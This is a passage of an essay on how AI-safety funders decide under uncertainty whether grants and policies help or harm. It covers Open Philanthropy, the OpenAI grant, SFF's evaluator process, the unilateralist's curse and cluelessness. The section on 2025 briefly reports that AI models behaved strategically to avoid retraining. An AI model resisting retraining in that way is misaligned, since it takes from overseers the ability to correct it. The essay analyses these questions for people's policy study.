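| First grant | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Second grant | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |

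The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected benefit, though positive, is only half that of the first. If a foundation can buy a unit of benefit elsewhere for $30,000, it should make the first grant and refuse the second. At that price, a $1 million grant has to produce at least 33.3 expected units, so a grant with a 40% chance of success can carry at most a 6.7% chance of harm.

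Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based giving", in which most grants may achieve little as long as a few succeed enormously. In Muehlhauser's example of a hit, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a 1991 study of Soviet nuclear weapons. The study helped persuade Congress to pass the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. The two foundations could be fairly sure that fewer loose warheads would be good. A funder with that sort of confidence can accept many failures, because a failed grant only wastes money.

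Open Philanthropy kept giving, but it mostly avoided goals when it was unsure whether they would help or harm. It funded research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, scholarships and career advice, and advice to governments through think tanks. It also backed the few goals it had come to think were positive, such as finding ways to be highly confident that an advanced AI system will work as intended. An account of this grantmaking lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly about AI governance.

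This spending is safer than lobbying for a disputed law, but it can still do harm. A scholarship recipient may later campaign for a harmful policy, or join a company and speed up AI. Muehlhauser acknowledged that even when work had probably helped, some doubt usually remained about whether it had helped or harmed overall.

### "Very little consensus"

Muehlhauser gave a blunter assessment the next year in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". An *intermediate goal*, such as tighter chip controls, is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single project. The experts disagreed even on whether faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and there was perhaps less agreement than a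 few years earlier.

As a result, Open Philanthropy couldn't spend money in this area as quickly as it wanted to. Few people shared its concern for the very long term and also had the right skills. It could have paid other people to pursue a useful goal for their own reasons, but it didn't know which goals were useful. Muehlhauser advised people entering the field to build skills and credibility for a later "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. If that period came this century, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

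A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that good goals were not hard to find, such as making sure that the people with power over AI are well equipped to make good decisions when they need to. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even on goals like this one, though some of the objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful. This goal is good almost by definition, but people disagree again when they have to choose a policy to achieve it. A government that understands AI better might regulate it well or decide to race.

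### What had changed by 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to favour particular rules. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's doubts about regulation and then describe how the foundation's position has developed. The work they consider valuable includes proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, such as SB 53, the bill that became California's transparency law for frontier AI.

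They explain that the evidence of danger had grown. AI models had behaved strategically to avoid retraining and improved rapidly at virology, and the heads of leading AI companies had said that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority. This is evidence that the risks are real, but it doesn't show that regulation reduces them instead of sending development abroad. The change probably came partly from the question becoming narrower. Requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety practices is much less likely to drive them out of the country than "tighter regulation" in general.

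The foundation now groups its work under visibility into what AI can do, safeguards, and the capacity to respond. People with very different views of AI can support most of this. But the foundation does take a side on one disputed question, as Berger and Oehlsen think it is very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI.

The foundation also still funds people who disagree with it and with each other. One group it funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while another, at RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The foundation held an essay contest to challenge its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper strongly at odds with those views. Funding conflicting studies can be worthwhile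 because each team may expose the other's mistakes.

### Asking the field

Open Philanthropy also commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to survey the experts. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. It asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, what overall plan they would propose for managing advanced AI, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

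The results have had little effect on public debate because Rethink Priorities never published them in the ordinary way. Anyone with the link can read a summary, but Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow a policy on what they may share. The survey is also old. One of its organisers later commented that it came before ChatGPT and other events that had "majorly changed the landscape" of AI governance.

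A survey like this has to report more than averages to be useful. If half the experts rate a goal at +3 and half at −3, it averages 0, the same as a goal everyone thinks is pointless. A funder can ignore the pointless goal, but should want to know why experts are split on the other one. More than half of the people Rethink Priorities invited did not respond, and their views may have differed from those of the people who did.

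### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, three years before it described its caution about whether its work would help or harm, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organisation's safety and governance work with one other board member. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation.

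According to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, OpenAI was mostly working to advance AI technology at the time. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting work that might be dangerous in exchange for some influence over how OpenAI did it.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected within weeks to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety project.

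In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant recalls that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, welcomed Open Philanthropy's involvement but would not have minded a refusal. The defender denies that the grant brought OpenAI into existence. On the board, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though the defender admits that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member made.

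Hoffman and the defender agree that OpenAI could have managed without the money. The defender concludes that the grant did little to speed up AI, while Hoffman concludes that what OpenAI gained was the endorsement, which could have helped it recruit people who worried about safety. Both can be right, in which case whether the grant helped or harmed overall depends on whether the board seat did more good than the endorsement did harm.

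Suppose, with invented numbers, that the endorsement did 15 units of harm and that the board seat had some chance of improving one decision by 200 units. The grant was worth making if that chance was above 7.5%. Its expected value was +5 units at a 10% chance and −5 at 5%. Nobody could tell whether the chance was 5% or 10% from what happened on one board, even with a full record of its meetings.

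People also disagree about whether OpenAI's progress has been good for the world. Those who think faster AI brings cures and prosperity sooner would count any acceleration as a benefit. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done net harm by advancing AI and increasing excitement about it. He agrees that, other things being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

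### Dividing the decision among several evaluators

A donor who doesn't want to rely on one foundation's judgement can consult several people and let each direct part of the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million of grants. About $29 million of that went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

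An evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant and how quickly this declines as the applicant receives more, rather than proposing a sum for each. Suppose an evaluator thinks that the first dollar to project A is worth 10 and that the value falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For project B, it starts at 8 and falls steadily to zero at $400,000. If there is $250,000 to spend, these estimates imply giving $100,000 to A and $150,000 to B, because at that point another dollar would be worth 5 in either place. Tallinn similarly estimates how valuable it is to defer to each evaluator. Software simulates the results of different choices, and Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

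The evaluators work in three groups, or tracks. There is also a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everybody's estimates. Some of the 2025 recommendations show how differently the groups could judge the same applicant:

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
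| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

An applicant can therefore receive a large grant because one group is enthusiastic. The zeros are harder to interpret. A track's evaluators may have given nothing because they thought the project harmful or useless, or because they preferred to spend their share on something else.

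When evaluators disagree about whether a project helps or harms, the funding process must distinguish harmful from useless. Suppose three evaluators value a project at +10, −20 and −20. If the process records the negative values as zero, the average is +3.3 and the project looks worthwhile, but the average of their actual values is −10. An evaluator in an earlier round suggested allowing negative numbers because the money went to whatever somebody most wanted to fund, even if others thought it would do serious damage.

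The tracks divide the evaluators by values rather than by disputed questions of fact. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that the fund created the fairness and freedom tracks in 2024 because each value tends to appeal to one political side, so a consensus of both sides may neglect it. Under the fund's definitions, a society is fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power.

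Two evaluators who both care about freedom could disagree about open weights because one expects them to stop a few companies from dominating everyone else, while the other expects them to help a dictator build a surveillance system. To include both views, a donor would have to choose evaluators for their factual beliefs, such as how soon they expect advanced AI or who they think benefits most from open models.

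Separate budgets also make more sense when people disagree about values than when they disagree about facts. Research won't settle a disagreement about values, so it may be fair to give each group a share. People who want the same thing but disagree about what a policy would do should first try to find out who is right, because otherwise part of the money will probably do harm.

In practice, the tracks did not stay separate. The freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, far more than the $2–4 million SFF had expected. Applications aimed at freedom received only $11.82 million in total, so at least $2.17 million of the freedom evaluators' money went to applications that did not target freedom.

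For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. One of that year's evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that evaluators had too little time and often misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One experienced colleague's curves had implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, which the colleague didn't believe. The organiser replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 of the roughly 200 applications. Even so, when a system calculates grants automatically from evaluators' numbers, a misunderstanding can lead to a grant, and small errors matter most for projects whose expected value is close to zero.

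*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that an ordinary foundation can follow a grantee from year to year and make funding conditional on what the grantee does. This is useful when it is unclear whether a project will help or harm, because the foundation can stop paying if the project starts to look harmful. The s-process's temporary evaluators find that harder, but they have reason to criticise one another's choices, while a foundation's staff may present a united front to the donor.

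### The unilateralist's curse

When several funders can each pay for a project, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them pays is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

With ten funders, the chance that at least one mistakenly backs a harmful project rises to 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when no funder is selfish, careless or biased towards action. Funders may be as likely to underestimate a project as to overestimate it, but only overestimates lead somebody to act.

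One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is strongest for projects that are only somewhat harmful. In the paper's model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error. If a project does as much harm as the size of a typical error (one standard deviation), each funder has a 16% chance of thinking it good, and the chance that at least one of five does is 58%. If it does twice as much harm, the chance that at least one does drops to 11%. That drop is reassuring only if funders' errors stay the same size as the stakes rise, and with AI, the errors may be largest for the projects that matter most.

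The model fits publishing an AI system's weights even better than it fits grants. A grant may be so large that only one or two funders can afford it, and they can stop paying later. Any single developer with a capable AI system can publish its weights, and no other developer can recall them.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. Sharing may not produce agreement, and sometimes people are afraid to spread the information itself.

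A funder can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what its favourable estimate would mean if everyone else had said no. Sensible bidders at an auction do the same, because the winner is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one version of the model, when two people can each act, each should do so only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

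Refusals by other funders can be strong evidence that a project is harmful. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as harmful, and each funder approves 40% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones. A funder that judges the project favourably and knows nothing else should put the chance of harm at 20%. If it learns that four others have independently refused, it should raise its estimate to 56%. Applicants have little reason to mention refusals, so funders have to tell each other about them.

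Finally, funders can agree to act only if enough of them approve. The table compares such rules for five funders who each have a 10% chance of approving a harmful project.

| Rule | Harmful projects funded | Good projects blocked, if each funder recognises 90% of them | Good projects blocked, if each recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can pay | 41% | Almost none | 8% |
| Two must agree | 8% | Almost none | 34% |
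| Three must agree | 1% | 1% | 68% |
| All five must agree | Almost none | 41% | 99% |

A majority vote works very well if funders can easily recognise a good project, but it blocks most good projects if they are often strange or new. Requiring all five funders to agree gives each a veto, so the most pessimistic one decides. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare the veto to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

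The best approval rule depends on how much harm the harmful projects do. Suppose there are 50 good projects that each do 10 units of good and 50 harmful ones, and funders recognise only 40% of the good ones. If each harmful project does 10 units of harm, requiring two approvals is best. The expected total is then about 291, compared with 256 if any funder can pay alone and 154 under majority voting. If each harmful project does 100 units of harm, majority voting is best, with an expected total of 116, compared with about −76 when two approvals are required.

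All these figures hold only if funders make mistakes independently. Funders who read the same reports and ask the same advisers may all make the same mistake. If they always do, the chance that somebody pays for a harmful project is only 10%, but a vote doesn't reduce it. Choosing people with different views makes voting more useful, but it also makes it more dangerous to let each of them act alone.

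Groups have sometimes managed to hold back together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They waited until scientists agreed on guidelines at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

But a rule against acting alone would have stopped some people who now look admirable. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that people in the past were often too obedient for other reasons, so the curse may have brought independent action closer to the right level.

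The curse may be weaker among large funders than the model implies. *It Only Takes One*, a working paper, finds that people usually act alone too often, but do so less when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high, because they fear being solely responsible. Only a few foundations can make a $30 million grant, and they know that critics will blame them if it goes wrong.

### When the worst grants do far more harm than the rest

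Muehlhauser's imaginary grant could do at most as much harm as good. For more on sign uncertainty, he refers readers to a 2020 paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Alexandra Oprea. Effective altruists often say that the best projects do hundreds or thousands of times as much good as typical ones, so finding them is worth great effort. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that many of the reasons for expecting this also apply to harm, so a few projects may do vastly more damage than those that merely fail. In statistical terms, the distribution of results may have a heavy tail on both sides.

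If so, avoiding the worst projects could be as valuable as finding the best. Suppose that of 100 projects, 98 do 1 unit of good each, one does 1,000 units of good, and one does 1,000 units of harm. Funding them all produces 98 units of good. A reviewer who removes only the harmful project raises the total to 1,098. If the reviewer also has a 50% chance of blocking the best project, the expected total is still 598.

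A funder can't learn much about rare disasters from its own record, just as *Challenger*'s nine successful flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The funder might not even recognise a harmful grant, since people still disagree about whether the grant to OpenAI did harm.

### Paying for both sides

Funders who disagree about whether a policy helps or harms may also spend money cancelling out each other's work. Bostrom and colleagues mention the risk of a costly "tug-o-war" when one party can undo what another has done. If one foundation spends $10 million campaigning for chip controls and another spends $10 million campaigning against them, the law may end up the same as if neither had spent anything. Even a single donor who lets several evaluators each direct a share of the money could pay for both campaigns, unless the evaluators compare plans first.

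The two foundations could do better by giving their money to something they both favour, such as independent tests of AI models. Suppose each values its own campaign at 10, the other's campaign at −10, and each $10 million spent on testing at 6.

| | The other funds testing | The other campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Fund testing | 12 | −4 |
| Campaign | 16 | 0 |

Both foundations prefer 12 to 0, but each gains by campaigning whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise may not be enough. Each could instead deposit $10 million with a third party that would pay for the tests only once it had both sums. Such a deal would be hard to arrange with a company that opposes a rule for commercial reasons. If the rule could cost it billions, the company would probably value the shared project at much less than 6. Berger and Oehlsen report that many AI safety efforts now face well-financed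 opposition.

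## What if another consideration reverses the answer again?

A government can correctly answer the question that seems to decide whether a policy helps or harms, and still do harm because of something it never considered. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares this to a hiker who carefully plans a route and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass needle has come loose. The plan is useless because the hiker no longer knows which way is north. Bostrom calls such a discovery a *crucial consideration*, an idea or argument that requires a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment.

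A series of crucial considerations can reverse the answer repeatedly, which Bostrom calls a *deliberation ladder*. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. One should fund it because it could improve medicine and energy, but it could also produce terrible weapons, so one shouldn't. Someone will develop it eventually, though, and it would be better if responsible people did, so one should fund it after all. But responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare, so one shouldn't. However, serious preparation starts only once a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, so one should start at once. But superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology couldn't do the same for AI, so AI should come first and one should oppose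 the funding. Opposing it, however, would antagonise the scientists whose help one needs to make nanotechnology safer.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ended there. He suspected such ladders are common when people try to improve the very long-term future, because they get so little feedback. By contrast, people who want to raise a family or have a good career can learn from the mistakes of billions who have tried.

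### A ladder for chip limits

The American limits on chip sales to China produce a similar ladder. The arguments below come from different authors, most of them discussed in earlier sections. The last comes from 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). The right-hand column shows which way each argument points, which isn't always what its author recommends.

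| Argument | Source | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress in computing hardware delays AI and leaves more time to prepare | Bostrom | For |
| Cutting China off gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain | Sastry and colleagues | Against |
| China will subsidise its chip industry whatever Washington does | Perry World House | For |
| A chip shortage leads Chinese developers to invent and publish more efficient methods | Hugging Face | Against |
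| A team with a lead of many years can slow down at the end to add safety measures | Bostrom | For |
| A country that fears total defeat may attack its rival's data centres | Katzke and Futerman | Against |
| A country with a big lead may find it easier to negotiate an end to the race | Karnofsky | For |

This may be less alarming than it looks. If the four arguments in favour came first and the three against came last, the verdict would change at most once. The verdict changes at every step only if each new argument outweighs the earlier ones combined. Suppose successive arguments are worth +16, −8, +4 and −2. The running total is 16, 8, 12 and 10, so the first argument decides the verdict. If they are worth +1, −2, +4 and −8 instead, the total is 1, −1, 3 and −5, and nobody should trust the latest verdict.

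Nobody has measured the seven arguments on a common scale. The estimates of Chinese chip production suggest that the second argument is fairly weak until at least 2030, but there is no comparable estimate of the risk of an attack on data centres.

Bostrom advises people to change their minds less than a new argument seems to warrant, because a later argument may reverse the answer again. Suppose a policy seemed worth +20 until a new argument lowered the estimate to −30. Someone who sees a 40% chance that a later argument will restore the old estimate should value the policy at 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × 20 = −10, so the policy still looks harmful, but much less so.

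### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Every action has countless consequences that nobody can foresee, but most of them don't prevent us from making a decision, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). For example, helping an old woman across the road slightly delays both people and everyone they meet, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children exist. A descendant of one of those children could become a dictator.

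These effects don't fade with time, and they probably don't cancel out in reality. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of good, the total is about 80 units from zero on average. But for every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help does. These possibilities cancel in the expected value, so we can ignore them when deciding. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness.

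In *complex* cluelessness, there are systematic reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments rest on different evidence, so we aren't justified in assuming that they cancel out.

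*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If the distinction holds, most disputed AI policies are complex cases. A shipment of chips might change which children are born, but cancelling it might equally do so. The shipment's effects on Huawei's revenue and on the risk of war are different, because people have specific reasons to expect them and disagree about their size.

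### When the probability is only a range

In a complex case, it may be impossible to justify any single probability. Suppose that in the two-state model, with payoffs of +100 and −60, the evidence is compatible with any probability of yes from 0.2 to 0.6. Philosophers call such a range an *imprecise probability*. The expected value of adopting the policy then ranges from −28 to +36, while doing nothing is worth 0. The switching probability, 0.375, lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so expected value doesn't rank the two options, and they are *incomparable*.

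This is different from a tie. If the probability were exactly 0.375, both options would be worth 0, and a bonus of 1 unit for adopting the policy would make adopting better. With the range, the same bonus only moves the expected value of adopting to between −27 and +37. Only a bonus of more than 28 units would make adopting better at every probability in the range.

Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows both options, because neither is worse at every probability. A strict rule forbids both, because each is worse at some probability. Under the third rule, which Greaves finds most promising, it is indeterminate which option is permissible. This might explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

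Two options can be incomparable even though a third is clearly better than one of them. The limited pilot is worth +50 if the answer is yes and −10 if it is no, so its expected value is between 2 and 26 when the probability of yes is between 0.2 and 0.6. It beats doing nothing throughout that range, so even someone with such vague beliefs has a reason to act. They still can't rank the pilot against full adoption, which is worse than the pilot at 0.2 and better at 0.6.

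### Picking one number anyway

Someone who has to decide can settle on a best guess and calculate as usual, and Greaves accepts that this may be the right answer. At the midpoint of the range, 0.4, adopting the policy has an expected value of +4. At the geometric mean, another common average, which is about 0.346, the expected value is about −4.6. The decision then depends on which formula is used, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

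In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, collects the main arguments for precise numbers and replies to them. One practical argument is that good forecasters beat chance on difficult political questions, so their guesses about which actions are better should also be worth something. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that such guesses are accurate when they concern all the consequences of an action, however distant.

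Each point seems right about a different question. A forecaster's estimate of Huawei's output in 2027 deserves some trust because others have checked many similar forecasts, but there is no such record for estimates of how chip limits will affect the next thousand years.

Another argument is that people who refuse to rank their options can end up worse off for no reason. Suppose an official regards adopting the policy and doing nothing as incomparable. It then seems permissible to give up the policy and do nothing, and later to accept a slightly more expensive version of the same policy. The official ends up with the original policy at a higher price. DiGiovanni replies that this argument treats each choice as though the earlier ones had not happened. An official who remembers turning down the cheaper version can refuse the more expensive one.

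### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Many people would respond to the bed-net problem by ignoring the distant future and saving the children. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a rule. It uses an example from Andreas Mogensen in which a donor chooses between bed nets and a charity that grants wishes to very sick children.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
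|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to bed nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Donate to wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for wishes, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets and the population grows. The expected value of wishes is 6 and that of nets is between −60 and +15, so the donor can't rank them. *Bracketing* removes the future people from the calculation, because the donor can't tell which choice is better for them. For the two children, nets are better by 10 to 1.

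More exactly, the rule is to find the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison comes out the same way at every probability in the range. If the same option is better for all those groups, the donor should choose it. Kollin and colleagues reject a simpler rule that removes each unclear beneficiary separately. In one of their examples, the simpler rule ranks an option worth 11 in total above one certain to be worth 20, only because it is unclear which of two people would receive the 20.

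Even the better rule can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues argue that people who plan ahead can still avoid a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Bracketing also gives no answer if an open release certainly helps hospital patients and certainly harms victims of fraud, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

Bracketing has a more serious problem for AI policy. Suppose chip limits are sure to harm chipmakers and their customers by 5 units, and their effect on everyone else is somewhere between −1 and +80. The total is between −6 and +75. Because the effect on everyone else could be slightly negative, bracketing removes it and rejects the limits because of the 5 units of harm. The rule ignores how lopsided the range is, so it tends to discard the main reason for any policy meant to prevent an uncertain disaster. Kollin and colleagues accept that bracketing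 favours help with predictable, near-term effects over attempts to shape the distant future.

### Leaving the decision to people who know more

Bostrom suggests avoiding hasty, irreversible actions, funding more analysis, and improving civilisation's capacity to think wisely about such questions. In the two-state model, this approach works well even when the probability is vague. If the government will learn the answer before it decides, its expected result is 100*p*, or between 20 and 60. At every probability in the range, that is better than either adopting the policy now or doing nothing.

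But the calculation assumes that the government will use the answer well. Karnofsky doubts this, and told 80,000 Hours that giving a government an option is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in power or what they will want. Suppose a future government has probability *r* of adopting the policy only when it helps, and otherwise adopts it only when it is harmful. Waiting then beats both alternatives across the whole range only if *r* is above about 0.71.

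DiGiovanni thinks leaving matters to the future fails as a general solution, because people can't predict the effects of trying to empower their successors any better than they can predict other effects. This is plausible for a vague aim such as making humanity wiser. It is less convincing for a particular reporting rule, since officials can check within a few years whether the rule produced useful reports and whether anyone acted on them.

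### Accepting that impartial reasons give no guidance

DiGiovanni's own argument starts from *unawareness*, the fact that many possible consequences have not occurred to anybody, or only in vague outline. It has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that they would rate it higher if they could add up all its consequences, for everyone and for all time.
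2. If their understanding of those consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Their understanding is in fact that coarse for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni argues that we can't avoid this conclusion by assuming that the unknown effects cancel out, because each effect we discover also changes what we should expect of the ones we haven't.

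A common objection is that this argument would also count against everyday choices, which people make sensibly despite being unaware of many consequences. DiGiovanni replies that people understand the mechanisms in everyday life and have a record of success, while those trying to improve the distant future keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle intermediate cases, such as a law that takes effect next year and aims to prevent epidemics over the following decade.

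In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for the best criticism of the argument. It attracted 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place, but the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton (a co-author of the bracketing paper), so they were unusually well informed but also unusually hard to convince. According to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the arguments could in principle influence the priorities of a funder, Macroscopic Ventures.

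Even if DiGiovanni is right, people still have other reasons to act. Honesty and compassion don't depend on adding up all the consequences, so an official would still have a reason not to hide a dangerous test result. Governments also rarely claim to serve all beings for all time. A government that aims to protect its citizens for the next 20 years can judge chip limits by that aim, though people who support AI policy for the sake of distant generations would find this a poor substitute.

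A narrower aim doesn't always remove the difficulty. Greaves points out that decisions about wars, taxes, careers and having children also involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. Greaves concludes that either feeling paralysed about philanthropy is a mistake too, or philosophers have not yet found the true cause of that paralysis.

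### Odds worse than 51 to 49

Karnofsky has spent years working on AI risk without much confidence that the work will turn out to have helped. In the 2025 interview, host Rob Wiblin asked whether the chance that a project does good is more like 60% or 51%. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky answered. He was judging projects by their effects on the very long-term future, and he expects the odds to move closer to even as people discover more considerations.

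His example is research on making AI systems do what people intend, which sounds safe. A promising method might draw researchers away from a better one, or make companies feel safe enough to take more risks. It might also help a small group control powerful AI and seize power.

A list on the Effective Altruism Forum, which begins with Karnofsky's remark, adds other ways in which AI safety work could do harm:

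- Bad regulation could make matters worse, and campaigning could turn people against the cause or make AI a partisan issue.
- Safety research could make AI more capable, and concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Companies could use weak safety work to appear more careful than they are.
- Preventing a takeover by AI could make a takeover by people more likely, which might be worse.
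- Strict control could make AI systems hostile, or harm them if they have interests of their own.

Some of these possibilities are better supported than others. The three companies exist and have sped up AI, although people disagree about whether that was bad. The harm to AI systems depends on whether they can have interests, which nobody knows how to test.

Karnofsky continues mainly because AI may be "the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage. He thinks AI is probably the most important cause, but not by orders of magnitude, and he wouldn't tell someone with a great opportunity to reduce poverty to take a mediocre job in AI instead.

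Wiblin objected that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely have a better than 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because errors partly average out across projects. If 1,000 projects each have an independent 51% chance of doing good, the chance that most of them do good is about 73%. With 10,000 projects, it is about 98%. But if all the projects depend on the same assumption, such as the idea that slower progress is safer, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 51%.

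### Do near-even odds matter if the gains and losses differ?

Whether a project is worthwhile depends on how much good or harm it could do, as well as the odds of each. If a project has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is 2. If the possible harm is 105 units instead, the expected value is about −0.5. When the odds are almost even, the result depends mostly on whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, and Karnofsky's figure doesn't include the size of either.

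Large stakes can make up for poor odds. Suppose a safer project has a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, for an expected value of 90. A project with a 51% chance of helping has a higher expected value if its possible gain and loss are equal and exceed 4,500 units, 45 times those of the safer project. People who believe AI will shape the whole future easily arrive at stakes that large.

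This works only if the 51% is reliable. If the chance of helping could be anything from 48% to 54%, and the gain and loss are each a million units, the expected value is between −40,000 and +80,000. Raising the stakes tenfold would multiply both figures by ten, and the project would be just as hard to compare with doing nothing.

A shorter time horizon may improve the odds. Wiblin thought some safety work had about a 60% chance of helping over the next 20 to 50 years, if it made any difference. Karnofsky broadly agreed that such odds are more reasonable for smaller aims, but said most people enter the field hoping for something larger. At 60%, a project is worth doing if the possible harm is less than one and a half times the possible good.
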